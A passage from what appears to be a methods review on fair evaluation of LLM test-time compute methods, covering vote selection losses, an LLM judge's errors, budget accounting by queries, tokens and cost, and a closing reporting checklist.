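The difference between the last two columns of the table comes from selection. Across 11 sets of candidates from the two models, a vote failed to return a correct workflow on 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks even though the candidates included one. These losses are larger than the differences in final accuracy between the methods, which were at most 11 tasks within any one model and run. An automatic format check removed some candidates before the vote, but it never removed a task's last correct candidate.

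In one task, the model had to create a high-resolution image and then use it in two analyses, one to identify objects and one to find landslides. With ordinary sampling, 25 of 32 attempts fed the result of the first analysis into the second instead of the image. The other seven were right, so the vote chose the wrong workflow. With the tree search's prompt, 29 attempts were right and only one made this mistake.

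A strict marking rule could exaggerate such losses, for instance by rejecting a workflow that lists independent steps in a different order. Chen and colleagues checked for this in 60 of the winning workflows that had been marked wrong. Only three were harmless reorderings, while 35 used a wrong tool and 22 passed the wrong information between steps. Three people reviewed these verdicts, but they could see an AI model's labels, which may have influenced them.

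A better judge might recover some of the lost workflows, so GPT-4o was given the three candidates with the most votes and the tools' specifications. It corrected 90 of the vote's errors but replaced 175 correct choices with wrong ones. Letting it overrule only close votes removed most of the harm but still produced no reliable gain.

These verdicts were additional to the generation budget. They used about 1,150 tokens per task, less than 1% of the total, but GPT-4o is larger and more expensive than GPT-4o-mini, so a token count would understate the judge's share of the cost.

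### What a fair report includes

Wang and colleagues proposed reporting accuracy against three budgets: queries, tokens and money. They preferred tokens as the most general measure. Their main tests allowed at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. A debate among six copies of a model over three rounds takes 18 queries. The first six are independent attempts, so the debate started with the same accuracy as a vote over six such attempts. After that, the debate improved more slowly than the vote, and its token use rose quickly because every copy had to read what the others had written.

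At equal budgets, a vote usually matched or beat the more elaborate methods. An important exception was the Game of 24, where tree search with GPT-4 stayed well ahead of the other methods, which levelled off early. With GPT-3.5, however, tree search did much worse than a vote. As Mirzaei notes, these tests used 100 questions per benchmark and gave no margins of error, so differences of less than about ten points could be due to chance.

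Methods under a shared limit also differ in how much compute they actually use. Mirzaei avoided this by matching the vote to each method's measured compute, using a single pool of 16 attempts per question for all the methods. Mirzaei repeatedly drew groups from this pool to estimate the vote's accuracy and compute at eight sizes from one to 16, then interpolated the values in between.

Hariri and colleagues extend these rules to the whole system. A report should describe the prompt, the sampling settings, the search procedure, the verifier, the stopping rule and the method of selection, because changing any of them can change the result. They also divide the cost into two parts:

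total cost = generation + evaluation

Evaluation includes scoring the attempts, deciding when to stop and choosing the answer. Generation and evaluation both include work that the program later discards. Elapsed time and memory need separate figures because seconds and gigabytes can't be added to a token count.

To test a selection rule, researchers can apply several rules to the same set of attempts, as Mirzaei did when comparing the model's own choice with a vote. This removes differences in generation, but it can't show how many calls a rule would save by stopping early. To test a complete method, researchers have to run each system separately, with its own attempts, and count all the calls it makes.

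Any score that uses the correct answer belongs in a separate column, even if it comes from a model. In one test by Hariri and colleagues, a verifier that could see the reference answers selected correct answers to 89.17% of the questions, compared with 78.33% for a vote. They treat the higher figure as a diagnosis of what the attempts contained, because a user would not have the reference answers.

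Margins of error should cover the sources of variation that matter. Resampling the questions shows how much the result depends on which questions the benchmark includes, but only repeating the run shows how much it would change if the models generated new attempts.

### A short checklist

- Give the number of calls, the tokens read and the tokens written for each model. Add elapsed time if the calls depend on one another.
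- Count retrieval, scoring, judging, selection and failed or discarded calls.
- Put training and index building on separate lines, with the number of questions that share them.
- State the prices and their date, and how much of the text came from a cache.
- Report what each method used, even if it stayed below its limit.
- Run independent sampling with the search's prompt, and with sampling settings tuned for it.
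- Report coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer separately.
- Say whether anything that guided, stopped or selected the attempts had access to the correct answer.
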